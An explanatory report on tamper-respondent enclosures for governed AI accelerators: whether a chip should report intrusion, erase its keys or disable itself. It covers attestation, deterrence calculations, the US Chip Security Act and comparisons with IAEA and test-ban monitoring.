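# What a governed AI chip should do when it detects tampering: report it, erase its keys or disable itself

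## What happens between a detected intrusion and the response

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), designed by Nvidia and a few competitors. Because developers of the most capable models need thousands of accelerators and few companies make them, researchers in AI governance have proposed using the hardware itself to check whether developers and states follow rules about AI. A governed chip is an accelerator with a mechanism that lets an outside party verify or restrict its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms that would report how much computation a training run used, confirm a chip's location, or stop a chip whose owner has no valid licence.

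Such a mechanism has to work against the chip's owner, whereas most chip security protects an owner's secrets from outsiders. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users themselves could be the attackers, and they have physical access to the hardware. They can image its circuits with an electron microscope, cut or add material with a focused ion beam, or extract a secret key and use it to send false reports. Some proposals therefore place accelerators inside a secure enclosure, a physical boundary whose sensors detect intrusion. The enclosure's designers must also decide whether, when a sensor fires, the hardware should report the event and keep running, erase its cryptographic keys, or permanently disable itself.

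O'Gara and colleagues define three terms that recur in this literature, all of which can apply to the same enclosure. *Tamper-resistant* measures make tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers, though not all. *Tamper-evident* measures let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply afterwards, but don't prevent it. *Tamper-respondent* measures (other engineers write "tamper-responsive") act on detected tampering, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

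### From the sensor to the inspector

In one common design, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure wall, and a circuit continuously measures its capacitance or resistance. Drilling into the enclosure damages the conductor and changes the reading. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists other things sensors can measure: the way radio waves reflect inside the enclosure, voltage glitches, laser light, radiation, temperature, and how fast the temperature changes. A battery has to keep the sensors running when the external power is off, since otherwise an attacker would unplug the machine before tampering with it.

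Electronics inside the enclosure then classify the reading. A knock in transit, a hot room or a power fault can also change the reading, so a change alone doesn't prove tampering. The simplest logic compares the reading with a threshold, while more elaborate logic looks for patterns. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype, built for battlefield devices rather than AI accelerators, that could tell two normal operating conditions from four types of physical attack. The design also includes a layered response and a recovery scheme to reduce false alarms. An alarm therefore means only that the system has classified a reading as possible tampering.

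The tamper response is automatic and has to finish before the attacker reaches whatever the enclosure protects. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing on the order of milliseconds. No person can review an alarm that fast. A designer who wants people to have a say must either choose a response they can reverse later or accept that the attacker may get in while they deliberate.

Some designs don't need a separate decision to respond to an intrusion. Manufacturing leaves every enclosure with slightly different electrical properties, and a circuit can measure these and compute a key from them. This is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, so the circuit computes the wrong key and can't decrypt anything encrypted with the right one. This works without a battery. However, deriving the key may take seconds, which Petrie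 and Aarne consider too slow for some attacks unless the design also uses active sensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a hybrid that derives the key at start-up, then monitors the enclosure and deletes the key if it detects tampering.

After the response, people take over, but they first have to learn of the alarm. An attacker can try to prevent this by cutting the network cable before drilling. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a message that all is well, and that somebody investigate any accelerator that misses one. An inspector then examines the enclosure. If the cause was innocent, an authorised party can return a surviving device to service, in some designs by giving it new keys (re-provisioning). Otherwise, the outside party can stop accepting the device's statements (revocation), and a regulator or treaty partner can impose whatever penalty the rules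 provide.

Inspectors can also check devices that have raised no alarm. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a design study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the chance of finding at least one altered device as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the fraction of devices that attackers have altered and *n* is the number inspected at random. The formula assumes that inspectors never miss an altered device they examine. If 5% of devices are altered, sixty inspections have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to about 45% if only 1% are altered.

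### Attestation and the three kinds of secret

Remote checks on a governed chip depend on attestation, a signed statement by which a device proves its identity and state to a distant party. Cloud customers already use attestation in confidential computing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes confidential computing as a set of technologies that protect data in transit, in storage and in use, often through an isolated environment that decrypts data only when a computation requires it. Attestation lets customers check that such an environment is genuine before they send it secret data.

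A typical exchange starts in the factory, where the manufacturer makes sure the chip holds a secret attestation key, then certifies the matching public key. Later, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip adds a description of its own state, such as a digital fingerprint of its firmware and, on a governed chip, the condition of its tamper sensors. It signs the number and the description together with the attestation key and sends them back, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old response as a new one.

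Attestation is no more trustworthy than the physical protection around the signing key, because a valid signature shows only that the signer holds the key. Someone who has copied the key out of a chip can sign a clean report on any computer while the chip runs a forbidden workload.

A governed chip may hold two other kinds of secret. One is a boot key, which the accelerator needs in order to start, for example because the manufacturer used it to encrypt the start-up firmware. The other kind consists of keys that protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and the data that the owner processes. The owner wants to keep the weight and data keys safe from thieves and spies, whereas the attestation key and the boot key protect the outside party, partly against the owner. A design that calls for erasing keys therefore has to specify which ones.

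### What each response leaves working

If the chip only reports the intrusion, the accelerator keeps computing, its keys stay in place, and the alarm appears in the next attestation, in a log or as a missing status signal. The intruder may by then have copied the attestation key, so the verifier has reason to discount anything the chip signs afterwards, but reports that arrived before the intrusion remain useful. A tamper-evident enclosure without electronics also reveals tampering, but more slowly, because nobody sees the evidence until the next inspection. MIRI gives the example of transparent resin full of reflective particles, whose exact distribution the auditing body has on record. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and faster to build than tamper-respondent ones, as they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

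Erasing keys, or zeroization, leaves the silicon intact but disables the functions that depend on those keys. Without its attestation key, a chip computes as fast as before but can no longer prove what it is. Without the keys to weights and data, it cannot read the models in its storage, though it could load others. Without its boot key, it cannot restart, but work in progress continues unless the response also forces a shutdown. If an authorised party can install new keys after an inspection, erasing the boot key locks the chip only temporarily. O'Gara and colleagues note that some commercial hardware security modules, which are separate devices for storing keys, already use zeroization.

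Permanent disablement stops the chip from ever computing again. Methods range from blowing fuses to physically damaging the chip. A later inspection can establish what triggered the response, but the owner still loses the accelerator. Disablement also does not necessarily protect secrets, since a fuse that blocks computation may leave a key readable in nearby memory. A designer who wants to both prevent computation and protect secrets has to add erasure.

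How much hardware a response affects depends on the size of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less tailoring to a particular accelerator. But a breach of a rack-sized enclosure puts every accelerator in the rack under suspicion, and technicians need to open larger enclosures more often because there is more hardware inside to repair.

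### Which attacker, and for what purpose

A report deters only an attacker who minds being reported. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) distinguish three settings on this basis, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt them:

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A cloud company with a reputation to lose might fit.
- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to escape notice, as a state might that has signed an agreement on AI and means to cheat on it.
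- In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A state that has seized the chips is the plainest case.

MIRI's study assumes a covert adversary and stresses how much this helps the defender. A covert adversary loses the first time inspectors catch it, whereas in ordinary computer security a single successful breach defeats the defender. The defender does not have this advantage against an adversary that acts openly.

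The right response also depends on whether an outside party wants to learn what chips did or control what they will be able to do. For verifying past use, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, so long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For guarantees about future use, they want the enclosure to permanently disable the device before an attacker can bypass the mechanism or extract its keys. Otherwise an owner could promise to respect a limit next year, then break open the enclosures and exceed it.

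If two governments agree to cap the size of training runs and one openly breaks its enclosures, the other learns that the agreement has collapsed, so the system has served its verification purpose. But the chips still run, and the cap no longer limits their use. Petrie and Aarne's pairing of purposes with responses rests on design reasoning rather than trials on accelerators. It also allows for intermediate responses. Erasing a boot key, for example, also restricts future use as long as the attacker cannot recover or replace what the key unlocked.

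### What exists in late 2026

As of October 2026, no accelerator is publicly known to be sold inside a tamper-respondent enclosure, though an unannounced one may exist. Vendors do offer encryption and attestation. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale system announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every data path across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so customers can verify its security cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. This encryption makes a tapped wire far less useful to a spy, but it does not by itself detect that somebody has opened the case.

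Some other computers come with such enclosures. FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, has four levels, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale that were certified at the highest, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. *Private Machines*, a page in HashiCorp's partner directory, describes one of them as the first cloud-ready server with that certification, which is a vendor's claim. Petrie and Aarne knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, although an older IBM model had been broken. They still judged that state attackers could likely compromise the best enclosures available, but found the cost per device hard to estimate.

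Heat is an obstacle to using this protection on accelerators. Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, whereas a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid must carry that heat across a boundary that ideally has no holes. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam that blocks any straight path inwards, or exchanging heat between two closed liquid loops at the enclosure wall.

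The published prototypes each cover only part of the sequence from detection to response. Researchers have built an enclosure that senses intrusion by radio, but Petrie and Aarne note that its detection tests used only metallic probes. Mehmet's talk at the Security BSides conference in Las Vegas, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), reported experiments in physically destroying an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. The results were mixed across the arrangements tried, and Mehmet left the connection to tamper sensors for future work. MIRI's study proposes metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, at an estimated material cost below 1% of the cluster's price. It is a paper design from a three-week research sprint, and it relies on guards and unannounced inspections. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also requires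 access controls, guarding and inspection.

One start-up, TamperSec, is working on a dedicated product. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions "tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators" in passing and cites "Happel (2026)", a reference that leads to TamperSec's website rather than a technical paper. "Tamper-proof" is a strong term, which O'Gara and colleagues use to mean that no relevant attacker could succeed, and the paper cites no test to support it. A recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong describes the product as a physical enclosure to protect against the theft of data and model weights and against the disabling of on-chip governance mechanisms. It lists the design of sensor layers among an engineer's duties. The description covers detection, but not whether an alarm would lead to a report,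 erased keys or a disabled chip. The two aims can call for different responses, since erasing keys could protect the weights without stopping an owner from reusing the chip.

None of these prototypes combines a sensor, a decision step and a response to protect a current accelerator. Most of the evidence on how the three responses perform therefore comes from security modules, payment terminals, meters and arms-control seals. These devices have different owners and attackers from an AI data centre, and their errors have different consequences.

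## The case for reporting and leaving the hardware intact

A governed chip that only reports tampering keeps computing, so the report alone doesn't stop anyone from using it. The argument for reporting is that owners won't tamper if they expect inspectors to notice, and that a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than the loss of a working accelerator. Reporting also preserves evidence, since inspectors can examine the working chip, its log and the damaged enclosure together.

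### From the alarm to a decision

The report starts as an entry in a log inside the enclosure. The log is useful against the machine's owner only if the owner can't edit it undetected. Commonly, each entry includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the entry before it, and the device signs the result with its attestation key. Changing or deleting an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. Petrie and Aarne want the security processor on a governed chip to have enough memory for months of logs, plus some secure memory for detecting changes to the rest. The same processor could sign certificates stating that a workload met an agreed rule, without disclosing the model or the data.

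A log doesn't help if nobody reads it in time, so the device also sends the verifier regular "all OK" signals, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Like other attestations, each signal needs a fresh random number, or an owner could replay old ones. If a signal is due every hour, cutting the cable leaves a gap in the record within the hour.

Reporting works only if the verifier treats a missing signal as an alarm. Otherwise, the easiest attack is to block the device's signal. A device that the owner can't produce has to count as an alarm too. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that wants to evade regulation to tamper with a small number of devices, which it could plausibly report as "lost" when inspectors come.

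A chip can also stop reporting for reasons other than tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about nine a day, while training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day. The number of missing signals could differ, since some interruptions wouldn't stop a chip from reporting and some signals would fail for other reasons. Still, a verifier probably can't send a team every time a signal is missing. It might start with an automatic retry and a short period for repairs, then ask the owner for an explanation, and send an inspector if the chip still doesn't report or the explanation doesn't fit the evidence.

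In the meantime, the verifier can stop accepting the chip's attestations. This revocation takes one database entry, and the verifier can reverse it if the chip passes inspection. Every chip needs its own attestation key, because if several shared a key, the verifier would have to reject all of them.

The harm from revocation depends on what the owner needs attestations for. A cloud company whose customers demand proof of genuine hardware would lose business, while an owner running private workloads might not care. The penalty could be stronger in a cluster that uses a protocol Petrie and Aarne describe, in which accelerators get each other's public keys from an external governance system before they exchange encrypted data. The system's operator could withhold a revoked device's key. The chip would still compute, but it couldn't exchange encrypted data with the rest of the cluster, which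 would make it far less useful for training a large model, since that takes thousands of accelerators working together.

Someone eventually has to inspect the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposed combining the attestations of a data centre's components with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. An inspector could then compare the time of an alarm with the door records and the footage. If a technician was replacing a fan in that rack at the time, the inspector would have an innocent explanation to check.

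### When tampering doesn't pay

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalised the attacker whom reporting is meant to deter in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Instead of demanding a protocol in which nobody can cheat, they asked for one in which the honest parties detect cheating with at least a fixed probability, which they called the deterrence factor. Whether that probability is high enough depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the probability of detection, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain from tampering. If cheaters keep the gain even after detection, tampering doesn't pay when

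*q* × *P* > *G*.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed twice the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and twenty times the gain if it is 5%. If cheaters who are caught also lose what they gained, the condition becomes *q* × *P* > (1 − *q*) × *G*, where *q* is the chance of detection, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. At 5%, the penalty still has to be more than nineteen times the gain.

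Legal penalties may fall well short of that. In 2018 the Export Control Reform Act, the American law that governs chip exports, set the maximum civil fine at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. If a large smuggler gains the full value of the shipment, the fine alone deters only when the chance of detection exceeds one half. Prison sentences and the loss of future supplies would add to the penalty, but a 5% chance of detection for a single device still looks like a weak deterrent.

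It looks much stronger for a fleet. Suppose the verifier catches each tampered device with probability 5%, independently of the others. All of 100 tampered devices escape with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Fourteen tampered devices are enough to make detection more likely than not. The formula resembles MIRI's formula for random inspections, but the exponent here is the number of devices the attacker alters, not the number inspectors examine.

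The benefit therefore depends on how many devices the attacker needs to compromise. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one device, while getting around licensing restrictions might require modifying thousands or millions. A 5% chance of detection per device could protect a cap on large training runs, but it would do little to stop a thief who wants one copy of a model's weights.

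The calculation's weakest assumption is that each tampered device escapes detection independently of the others. An owner who has a spare enclosure of the same type can practise on it in private and use the attack only once it works reliably. The tampered devices then tend to escape together. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the verifier can recognise the attack and catches every device, and a 95% chance that it catches none. Each device still has a 5% chance of being caught, but tampering with more devices no longer increases the owner's risk of being caught.

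| Tampered devices | Chance of at least one detection if each device carries an independent 5% risk | The same, but with an even chance that the attack is undetectable | Detection of all devices or none, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49.7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance of detecting tampering with an accelerator enclosure. Still, a verifier probably gains little from adding more sensors of a kind the attacker has already defeated. It needs other sources of evidence that would fail for different reasons. Petrie and Aarne suggest layering several kinds of tamper evidence and combining them with random inspections, intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers.

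Whistleblowers matter because tampering with many chips requires many people. Petrie and Aarne compare such tampering to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed. They expect a company to confine tampering to a few trusted employees, which limits how many devices it can alter. A state could assign hundreds of specialists, and probably has less reason to worry that one of them will report it.

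### Why researchers would start with tamper evidence

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verifying past use, and their research plan puts it first. They call for a best-effort tamper-evident enclosure within one to three years, and estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years. The plan includes maintenance rules so that nobody can pass off tampering as a repair. An enclosure that could withstand a state acting openly might become a separate project, and they think governments with access to classified research may be better placed to assess it.

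Reporting is appealing in large part because it could be deployed quickly. A tamper-evident enclosure could go around existing accelerators, whereas Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. That would be too slow for an agreement reached on short notice.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), in which Aarne, Fist and Withers set out their three adversarial settings, reaches a similar view. The report, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes starting with firmware updates that add simple operating licences to exported chips, and calls tamper evidence "a promising and relatively feasible next step". It argues that tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later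 generations of chips could then move towards full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. CNAS adds that somebody would have to track who owns the chips, since inspectors can't visit hardware they don't know about.

Both recommendations are design judgements that are not based on a trial in a working data centre. They also assume that inspectors will have access, so the law or treaty that gives them access is as important as the enclosure.

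### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to such a law in the United States is the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. It covers where exported chips are, not what their owners train on them, and it doesn't require secure enclosures. But it relies on reporting, and its text shows how legislators might handle a failed check.

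House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, gives the vote as 42 to 0.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to issue a rule requiring reports to its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Reports would be due whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The requirement would cover evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, including efforts to disable or spoof the mechanism. The rule would also have to allow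 people a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they report.

Much as with the status signal, a missing confirmation is enough to trigger the report, so the government doesn't have to prove smuggling first. However, the bill requires people and companies, not the chip itself, to send the report.

A later version weakened the duty. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors, offered a revised text as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the rule "may include" the reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out. The amendment lists the mechanisms that would qualify:

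- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements, by an American company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for (the text calls these "attestations", but a company makes them, not a device);
- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server;
- other methods that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

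Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The text would not apply to chips inside the United States. Violations would carry the existing penalties under the Export Control Reform Act. Within two years, Commerce would have to study methods of preventing tampering, including the cost of defeating them at scale, and it could then require stronger mechanisms.

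According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Act would let officials find diverted processors but not switch them off. Representative Bill Foster, another sponsor, apparently wants to go further. He plans to propose a bill next year that would require operators of advanced processors to hold a licence, which each processor would have to verify before connecting.

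Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. If owners know the date, they can move incriminating hardware off site before the inspectors arrive. This matters for deterrence because the calculations above assume that owners can't arrange for inspectors to see only clean devices. Rehman also criticises the reporting rule's one-year deadline, which was 180 days in the original bill, and the decision to make a government record of chip locations and users optional.

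The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) recounts that Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

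The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act by November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final package. Her sources described the changes to the Act and two related bills as minimal. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, so it remained unclear whether the duty to report tampering would be mandatory. Eastland also reported that Nvidia would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that rent out AI computing power) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for government audits, but tracking a processor's location is different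 from detecting that somebody has opened it.

### What nuclear inspectors do after an alarm

Arms control has a longer record of responding to signs of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals containers of nuclear material so that its inspectors don't have to measure the contents again on every visit. To check a traditional metal seal, inspectors compare the unique marks inside its cap with a record made before the seal was attached. A broken seal means that the agency can no longer assume the contents are unchanged, but it doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have damaged the seal by accident. Inspectors therefore ask the operator for an explanation and measure the material again.

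The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also reports possible tampering without shutting down the station. Its stations send signed data to Vienna, in a format that reserves status flags for events such as an open vault door, a broken seal or moved equipment. Analysts keep receiving data from a flagged station and can decide how far to trust them. A flag doesn't automatically lead to an on-site inspection. Under the treaty's text, a member state has to request one, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council have to approve it.

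In both systems, an alarm does not in itself accuse the operator of tampering, so an innocent operator has a chance to explain it. Petrie and Aarne think that seals and round-the-clock cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material could be fairly simple to adapt, and they note that data centres typically have cameras already. They also warn that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do so across a large fraction of a data centre without being noticed.

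Checking for losses after a breach is harder with chips than with nuclear material. If a seal on plutonium is broken, an inspector can measure the plutonium to find any shortfall. Copying an attestation key removes nothing from the chip, so an inspector who finds a hole in the enclosure may be unable to tell whether the intruder copied the key. The cautious course is to revoke the old key after any confirmed breach and give the device a new one, even if everything still seems to work.

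### Where a report is not enough

If the chip only reports tampering, an attacker may also have time to copy its key before the verifier responds. A sensor may fire within milliseconds, but the report still has to reach the verifier, and an attacker who has cut the cable has until the next status signal is due, plus any time the rules allow for repairs. If the attacker can extract the key in that time, they can sign the overdue signal on an ordinary computer, blame the gap on a loose connection, and keep reporting that the chip is healthy indefinitely.

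Short intervals between signals help, but a long repair period can undo the benefit. If extracting the key takes three days, a verifier that inspects every device after one day of silence will probably arrive in time, and one that waits a week won't. Designers can also make the device regularly replace its signing key and erase the old one, so that a thief can't rewrite earlier log entries. The thief could still use the current key to forge future signals. To prevent that, the hardware would have to erase the current attestation key when the alarm occurs, which goes beyond reporting.

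A site with no outside network can't send out status signals. The owner can carry signed logs out, or inspectors can collect them, but the verifier may then learn of an alarm weeks late. For isolated chips, Petrie and Aarne discuss operating licences that expire unless renewed, possibly over a one-way link that only lets data in. The issuer could demand the signed log before renewing. But if a licence lasts three months, an example they use, an owner who tampers at the start has time to complete a training run as long as Llama 3's 54 days. The chip also stops when its licence expires, so this remedy too goes beyond reporting.

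Reporting works worst against an owner who ignores penalties. If the largest penalty anyone can impose is smaller than the gain from tampering, even certain detection won't deter it. In December 2002, North Korea removed IAEA seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. The monitoring worked, and other governments knew within days. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

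Those governments had almost four years between the alarm and the test, and still did not prevent the test. An owner who breaks open the enclosures of working accelerators can start a forbidden training run the same day and may finish it within two months. A report would be useful against such an owner only if other governments had a response that takes effect in weeks.

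## The case for erasing keys

If a chip only reports tampering, an intruder who copies its attestation key can keep sending the verifier reports that the chip is healthy. Zeroization prevents this by erasing the key before the intruder reaches it. Erasure also works against a state that has openly seized the chips and can ignore any penalty, because there is no key left to read. Because erasure doesn't damage the silicon, an authorised party may be able to inspect the device, give it new keys and return it to service.

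Researchers showed in 2025 that the threat to keys is practical by using physical access to extract attestation keys from commercial secure processors. O'Gara and colleagues note that the physical security of today's trusted execution environments (isolated areas of a chip that run sensitive code and sign attestations) does not address untrusted operators or uninspected sites.

Erasure helps only if the sensors detect the attack. An attacker could still obtain keys by bypassing the sensors, or by staying outside the enclosure and inferring a key from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

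### Why secrets are easier to destroy than hardware

O'Gara and colleagues observe that information is generally easier to protect than functionality, because a device can delete it. A key may be only 256 bits long, and a small circuit can overwrite it or cut off the power that maintains it. Ruining a large processor takes far more energy, which the enclosure would have to store.

Hardware can erase keys very quickly. Smith, Arnold and Kisley (2021) state in *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* that IBM's hardware security module erases its secrets within 100 nanoseconds of detecting an attack. In that time, a drill bit advancing at one millimetre per second would move a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom. The 100-nanosecond figure comes from the manufacturer and applies to a small plug-in card.

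Model weights take longer to erase than keys. While a model runs, its weights usually sit unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, which holds 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100. Petrie and Aarne put that memory's speed at roughly three terabytes per second, so overwriting all of it would take at least 27 milliseconds, more than 250,000 times as long as IBM's module needs to erase its keys. An attacker could cut the power before the chip finished.

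The designer can avoid this by encrypting the memory, so the chip only has to erase the key. Petrie and Aarne make an order-of-magnitude estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of its computing power. Encrypting only the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators, would take about 3%. Dedicated encryption circuits might lower both figures, but a chipmaker would have to build them in.

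### What the owner loses with each key

A chip that has erased its attestation key can still compute, but nobody can use it to sign a report that it is healthy. An intruder therefore can't use a long repair period to extract the key and forge the overdue status signals.

If a chip erased its attestation key, its owner would lose any customers who demand proof of genuine hardware, as with revocation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks signed evidence from the GPU and the computer's main processor before a customer's virtual machine receives secrets such as the keys to a model. The check typically happens once, at start-up, so erasing the attestation key wouldn't interrupt a workload that had already passed.

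The owner might also lose access to a cluster. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for encrypted clusters, each accelerator creates a **session key** for the data it sends and encrypts that key with the public keys of the accelerators allowed to receive the data. A chip that has erased its private key can't recover new session keys, even if the cluster's operator hasn't yet revoked it. But it may still hold session keys from the current job, which Petrie and Aarne warn could let an attacker read or forge transmissions from other accelerators. The tamper response therefore needs to erase those session keys too.

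Erasing the **keys to weights and data** mainly protects the owner. A thief who steals the server gets only encrypted files, while the owner can reload the model from a copy elsewhere and may lose only the work since the last backup. AI developers have their own reasons to fear theft, so this response is attractive to them. It does almost nothing to restrain an owner who deliberately opens the enclosure, because the owner can copy the weights and data first.

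Erasing the **boot key** restricts computation itself from the next start-up onwards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two similar methods. A chip could delete the calibration constants that its input and output circuits need, or it could delete the configuration of reconfigurable logic that performs a sensitive function. In each case the hardware depends on information that the chip can erase quickly.

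| What the chip erases | What stops | What the owner can still do | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | New signed reports, and entry to clusters that require the key | Run private workloads on the chip | Inspection and a newly certified key |
| Session keys | Encrypted exchange with other accelerators in the current job | Compute on the chip alone | A new key exchange, if the chip still has its private key |
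| Weight and data keys | Access to encrypted models and data on the device | Load other models, or the same ones from a backup | The owner's copies of the keys |
| Boot key | The next start-up | Finish the current job, unless the response forces a restart | An authorised party installing a new key |

Erasing the attestation key can make the log harder to trust. IBM's module signs its log records when somebody reads them out, according to Smith and colleagues. A governed chip built that way could not sign its log after an alarm had erased the key. A better design would sign each entry as the chip writes it, so that inspectors could still verify everything recorded before the erasure.

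### How storage affects erasure

Keys are easiest to erase from memory that needs constant power. IBM stores its module's device key, which proves that the module is genuine, in battery-backed memory, so the module can protect the key while the computer is off and still erase it almost instantly. A customer can also erase everything by cutting a wire loop that disconnects the battery, even if the module is broken and no longer accepts commands. The drawback of battery-backed memory is that a flat battery erases the key too.

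By contrast, Nvidia describes the signing key in its GPUs as fused at manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. A fuse stores a bit as a tiny electrical link that is either intact or burnt, so it is convenient for a permanent identity, but cutting the power won't erase the key.

To destroy a fused key, the chip would have to burn more fuses until the original pattern was unreadable. If the key consists of 256 random bits, about 128 of its links are still intact. Burning them takes more time and energy than clearing battery-backed memory, so the enclosure would need enough stored energy to finish the job after an attacker cut the power. The chip would also have to allow changes to those fuses after it left the factory, and NVIDIA describes no such function. Even with that function, the chip would need a spare set of fuses to receive a new identity later.

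A chipmaker could instead derive the signing key from two secrets, one in fuses and one in battery-backed memory. Erasing the battery-backed secret would make the fused one useless, and installing a new battery-backed secret would produce a new signing key. This would require changing the chip's design, so it wouldn't help with GPUs already in use.

For existing GPUs, the enclosure could contain a separate security processor with its own erasable key. The verifier would require two signatures, one from the GPU and one from the enclosure. An intruder might still copy the GPU's key but couldn't forge the enclosure's signature. But a cloud customer who checked only the GPU's signature could still be fooled, so somebody would also have to revoke the GPU's certificate.

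Chips with erasable keys are already on sale outside the AI market. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) describes a monitoring block for its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, which combine processors with reconfigurable logic. The block can erase a key in battery-backed memory and accept alarms from sensors elsewhere in the product. The company building the product has to connect those sensors to the block and supply the enclosure.

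### Enclosures that generate their own key

A physically unclonable function can let a device derive a key from its enclosure instead of storing the key. In a design by Vincent Immler and colleagues (2018) that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device computes a key from the enclosure's physical fingerprint and uses it to encrypt its other secrets. The key doesn't exist in digital form when the power is off, and the device can't compute it again after a breach.

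This avoids the fuse problem, since there is no stored key to erase. But the measurements vary a little with temperature and age, and the circuit has to correct for this. With too little correction, an undamaged device may fail to start, and with too much, the key may still be recoverable despite a small hole.

The device is most exposed while it is running, because it has derived the key and decrypted its secrets, so it also needs active monitoring. Petrie and Aarne add that probes could pick up the key as it passes through wires and registers. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the fingerprint.

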